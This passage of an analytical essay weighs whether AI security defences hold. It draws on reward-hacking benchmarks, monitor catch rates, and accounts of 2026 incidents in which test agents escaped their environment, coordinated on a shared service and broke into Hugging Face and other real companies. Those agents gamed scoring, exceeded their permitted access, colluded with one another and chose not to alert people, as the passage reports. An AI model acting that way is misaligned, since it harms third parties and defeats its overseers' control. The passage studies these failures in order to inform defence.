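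At moderate uncertainty, waiting leads to more attacks but wastes less money on unnecessary defences, and the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. At high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to act gives up, but one who can respond to attacks still has good reason to block the most likely threats. A company that suffers an occasional breach may therefore have chosen its defences sensibly.

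Waiting works because each attack costs the defender only 2.5% of the asset's value. Suppose a $1 million asset has ten suspected weak points, each costs $10,000 to fix, and attackers can use two of them. Fixing all ten immediately costs $100,000. Waiting for two attacks at $25,000 each and then fixing those two weak points costs $70,000. But if the first attack destroys the asset, waiting costs $1 million. In this example, waiting is cheaper only if each attack costs less than $40,000.

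If a first attack would do too much damage, defenders have to learn their weak points some other way, such as by having people or AI agents attack a copy of the system. Each attack then causes almost no loss, and defenders can repeat the cycle as often as their budget allows. These tests only reveal weak points that exist in the copy and that the testers can find.

### Hardening the tasks that agents do

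AI developers can work this way with the tests they give to agents, because cheating on a practice task does little damage. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), 13 language models did long tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task could be done honestly or with shortcuts. One task was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps because it noticed a folder meant for the scoring program and copied the completed list from it.

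Across all models and tasks, 6.5% of runs included an exploit. Thaman then tried four defences, separately and together.

| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Varying file names or adding random codes to intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checking each step of the work | 4.4% |
| Hiding files the task doesn't require | 4.1% |
| Strict scoring outside the agent's reach | 3.8% |
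| All four | 0.8% |

If each defence had independently stopped the same share of exploits as it did alone, the four together would have left 1.3%. The actual result was lower, so the defences probably covered different tricks. They also did little harm to honest work, since the models completed 82.8% of tasks with the defences on and 83.2% without them. When the folder was no longer available, o3 solved the log task honestly.

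The low rate may not last when tasks get harder. In another comparison, Thaman made honest solutions more laborious but left the shortcuts unchanged. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

#### Flaws that need separate repairs

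The four defences work on many tasks at once, much like Anderson's compiler. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) found many flaws that can't be fixed this way. They started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and told AI agents to look for ways to pass the checks without doing the work. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second round of testing, they confirmed that 331 tasks, or 18%, were open to cheating.

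The flaws were in the individual tasks rather than the software that ran them, so a single repair could not remove them all. Of 3,632 successful hacks, 2,243 involved a program that passed the tests but did no real work. Hiding files would not stop an agent from writing such a program, because the tests check too little, so someone has to write better tests for each task. Only 529 hacks involved reading the checking program or the answers, which tighter file access could prevent.

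These agents were told to cheat, so the 331 tasks show where flaws exist, not how often agents would exploit them unprompted. Thaman's agents were given no such instruction, so the two results are compatible. General defences can make cheating rare even when many tasks contain a flaw that an agent trying to cheat could use.

Developers can also monitor agents on tasks they haven't repaired. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run looked. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it could see only the actions and their results. Monitoring may keep a hack from counting as a success, but it is a weak substitute for repairing the task if the agent's reasoning is unavailable.

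#### What the remaining 0.8% means

Someone who holds the usability objection would see the fall from 6.5% to 0.8% as a success. A thousand runs would contain about eight exploits instead of 65. If each exploit does a similar, limited amount of harm, the defences prevent 88% of the harm. This is a reasonable way to judge cheating that slightly inflates a test score.

Someone who holds the weakest-link view would ask how likely at least one run is to contain an exploit. If runs are independent, that probability depends heavily on the number of runs.

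| Number of runs | Chance of at least one exploit at 6.5% | At 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99.97% |

If one exploit is enough to cause a disaster, the defences help a developer who runs an agent ten times but barely help one who runs it a thousand times. Which of the two readings applies depends on whether harm adds up gradually, as in Hirshleifer's sum of efforts, or a single failure determines the outcome.

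The 0.8% is also an average across 13 models, so it could result from very different situations. If only one model still cheated, it would do so in about 10% of its runs, and a developer could avoid the problem by using another model, but switching would not help if all 13 cheated at the same low rate. The rate also excludes any exploits that the benchmark's detection rules missed. On the weakest-link view, these missed exploits matter most, because nobody will fix a flaw they don't know about.

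## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face as a test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI found several previously unknown flaws in a single piece of software, left their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Two detailed accounts let readers check the weakest-link argument against what happened. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

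### From the first alert to the discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to use a given flaw in a program to read a secret value. Many were mistakenly given impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the target programs, the specified flaw cannot be used to reach the secret. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access, but all could fetch software packages through a shared internal service called Artifactory.

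On 26 June, agents in an earlier round of the test took administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised the first alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents overloaded Artifactory, and it went down late on 4 July. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used, then restarted testing on 7 July.

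Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round and intended each to work alone. That evening, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in Artifactory, and others answered. About 1,200 agents eventually used Artifactory as a message board, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

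The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July and involved about 700 agents. They ran their own code inside the company's live systems, read private data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI found evidence connecting that activity to Hugging Face.

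### Several flaws in one shared service

The premise that at least one flaw lies on the agent's path clearly holds here. Artifactory, the agents' main route to the internet, had many flaws. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the release notes for a repaired version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison 2026). During a later review, OpenAI's models found some of the vulnerabilities it reported, so the agents in the incident may not have known about all eight.

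Suppose each of the eight had a 30% chance of being usable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one was usable would be 94%, and fixing one would lower it only to 92%. Events after the first fix are consistent with numbers like these. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and an agent was on the internet by 00:06. Other runs may have started earlier that day, but the fix clearly didn't hold the agents back for long. On 13 July they regained administrator control of Artifactory through another flaw.

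Repairing the flaws one at a time did little, but they were all in Artifactory. On 20 July OpenAI cut off its research environment's access to Artifactory, and it later removed the service from that environment. Like Anderson's better compiler, this dealt with many flaws at once, including any that nobody had found. This approach works only when the defender can do without the service.

### Agents that shared what they found

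Agents with seemingly unsolvable tasks did most of the searching. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. This fits the earlier comparison between an exploit and the best honest route. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and find the board.

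Most agents never joined in. If OpenAI launched 30,000, about 4% (1,200) used the board and 2.3% took part in the attack. At a 4% rate, there is a 44% chance that no agent in a trial of 20 would use the board. The true chance would probably be higher, because most of the 1,200 joined a board that another agent had started. A small test could easily have missed behaviour that was almost certain to appear at full scale.

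Once one agent had found something, the others could use it. On 10 July, a single agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had exposed online, and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract private data from the company's servers. After another agent confirmed that it worked, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Cheating spread similarly in Vaid's experiments, but the researcher had planted the first example.

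Training may have prepared the agents to communicate this way. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that agents had occasionally communicated through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced the habit. The research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack had also trained while an earlier message board existed. During the test, an agent may only have had to notice that it could do the same thing again.

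### Access that earned the agents nothing

The agents exploited flaws to gain access on a large scale, but their goal was to pass the test. The two accounts disagree about whether the intrusion helped them do so. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Its later technical report says the agents completed their objectives.

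The full investigation doesn't support that description if the objective was a passing score. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. OpenAI may have been referring to the private files the agents took from CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. But interest in the attack fell, partly because it produced nothing useful for tricking the scorer. One leading coordinator sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had to exploit, but they found none. By 13 July, the agents had not found the general way round the scorer that they were looking for.

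Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret values for their tasks. They didn't submit them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a checker to read the record of their work and reject any value obtained without the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated value.

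This complicates both sides' arguments. The agents had a usable exploit but didn't use it because they thought they might be detected, as the usability objection predicts. However, an agent with an impossible task gains nothing by returning to honest work. These agents looked for another exploit because of the check they imagined, and that search led them to Hugging Face. Deterring a harmless form of cheating may therefore make a harmful one more likely if the agent has no honest alternative.

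The evidence that the agents gained nothing from the intrusion has gaps. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Nobody has established why, and those agents may not have had time to use what they had learned. Wijk and colleagues didn't look closely at what agents finally submitted. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The finding is best read as showing no sign of any gain by 13 July.

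### What the agents had to lose

Some agents did weigh the risks, consistent with the usability objection. One proposed an experiment that would send information about the scorer to the board after an agent had submitted its work. It then cancelled its own version because it put the possible benefit below 5% and the risk of ruining its task perhaps above 20%.

Other agents accepted such risks to inform the group. Coordinators sought out agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could end their runs. They also approached agents that had already seen the calculated value and so expected the checker to fail them. One of these still had a very large budget, but reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. When another agent's experiment apparently ended its run for good, others posted warnings not to repeat it. The warnings let hundreds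 of agents on the board learn from a failure that would have taught a lone agent nothing.

The agent's loss if caught (L in the inequality for detection and penalties) was therefore close to zero for many of the volunteers. This supports the earlier point that threatening one copy does little when others can carry on. It is weaker evidence that agents will sacrifice a task they expect to complete, since most volunteers had little left to sacrifice.

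Rules seldom stopped the agents either. They often noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and many carried on anyway. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. The agents do seem to have avoided needless damage. In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis says the agent was somewhat cautious and "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the site's public models and datasets.

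### Alerts that came too late

Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, and most of them failed. If each failure had set the attacker back much, that record would strongly support the usability objection. But the company told Fortune that AI agents can test more paths than earlier attackers and replace failed ones faster. In this attack, the actions that worked were enough to get the attacker in.

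The count also gives a rough estimate of the risk of capture. If the company stopped the agents after 17,600 actions, the risk was about 1 in 17,600 per action. Under the formula for success before capture, an agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of success per action would then succeed first about 95% of the time. Real attacks don't consist of independent actions, and the company's detection system looked for patterns across many signals, so the estimate is only good to an order of magnitude. The estimated risk is still far below the 1% to 50% risks of capture that make repeated attempts look hopeless.

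Hugging Face uses AI models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of several signals eventually revealed the intrusion. By then the agents had gone, in under 13 hours over a weekend, from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a person within minutes on any day. Removing the agents protected only what they had not yet reached. Much of the activity had ended before the company acted, because many agents had stopped on 12 July.

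OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The alert of 27 June and then the investigation of the outage followed, but the incident responders did not grasp the message board's importance. The models of deterrence treat noticing an agent and stopping it as one event, but here people repeatedly noticed the agents without stopping them. A count of alerts would therefore have made the defences look better than they were. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion.

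The premise that nobody removes the flaw first therefore held only because of how the defenders responded. The agents' success depended on OpenAI restarting the test with the same shared service when it already knew that agents had taken control of that service once.

### How much one case can show

OpenAI had switched off some of its products' normal safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and with simpler instructions than agents in OpenAI's products. In tests after the incident, the company found that its product instructions and the software around the model could make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times rarer. If a hundredfold reduction had applied here, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700, and they might never have found one another or got into Hugging Face. But a reduction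 of that size isn't enough for someone who needs no agents to attack, particularly if more agents are running.

The agents' task was hacking, so they had a reason to look for security flaws and instructions to exploit one. This makes the case weak evidence about an agent that books travel or writes reports. However, some of the earlier episodes in OpenAI's report began with ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open, and it tried unsuccessfully to get internet access through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing protein file. In a third training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the machine and changed the time anyway, and training rewarded it for doing so. In all three tasks, as in the impossible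 ones in ExploitGym, something prevented the agent from completing the task honestly.

People also hear about incidents like this one because the agents succeeded. Failed attempts rarely make the news, so a list of successful intrusions can't show how often attempts succeed. The spreadsheet agent's failed attempt became public only because OpenAI searched its records after the later success. Some successes also go unnoticed, so the public record could omit intrusions as well as make attempts look more successful than they are.

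### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model entered a real organisation's systems in six of them, which suggests a rate of about one in 23,500. At that rate, 100,000 runs would have a 99% chance of including at least one such case. Four of the six runs involved the same test and the same victim, and counting them as one event lowers the chance to 88%. The rate would be much higher among runs that actually had an internet connection.

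Anthropic later ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, and says it found no cases of similar severity beyond the original three incidents and a fourth it had identified in August. This partly answers the worry about selection, because the company looked for incidents instead of waiting for a victim to complain. Neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

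These models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so they didn't have to break out. Each worked alone, and in the first three incidents the models needed only basic security weaknesses to get in. The cases are good evidence that real systems have easy flaws that agents can exploit, but they are weaker evidence than the OpenAI case about whether agents can get past determined defences.

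A model has no reason to consider harm to a victim it thinks is imaginary, but that explains only part of what happened. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of its run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. After this analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that they had acted recklessly.

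A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, identified its target as real and stopped on its own. When researchers reran it from earlier points in the same attack, it usually kept going, so the original stop was weaker evidence than it first appeared that newer models would leave a usable exploit alone. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. If ten such runs were independent, a 30% rate would still give a 97% chance of at least one severely harmful action.

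The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model again ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September. With four developers affected in one year, the intrusions are hard to attribute to one unusual research model at OpenAI. The same reasoning does not extend to the coordination among hundreds of agents, since all four of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone.
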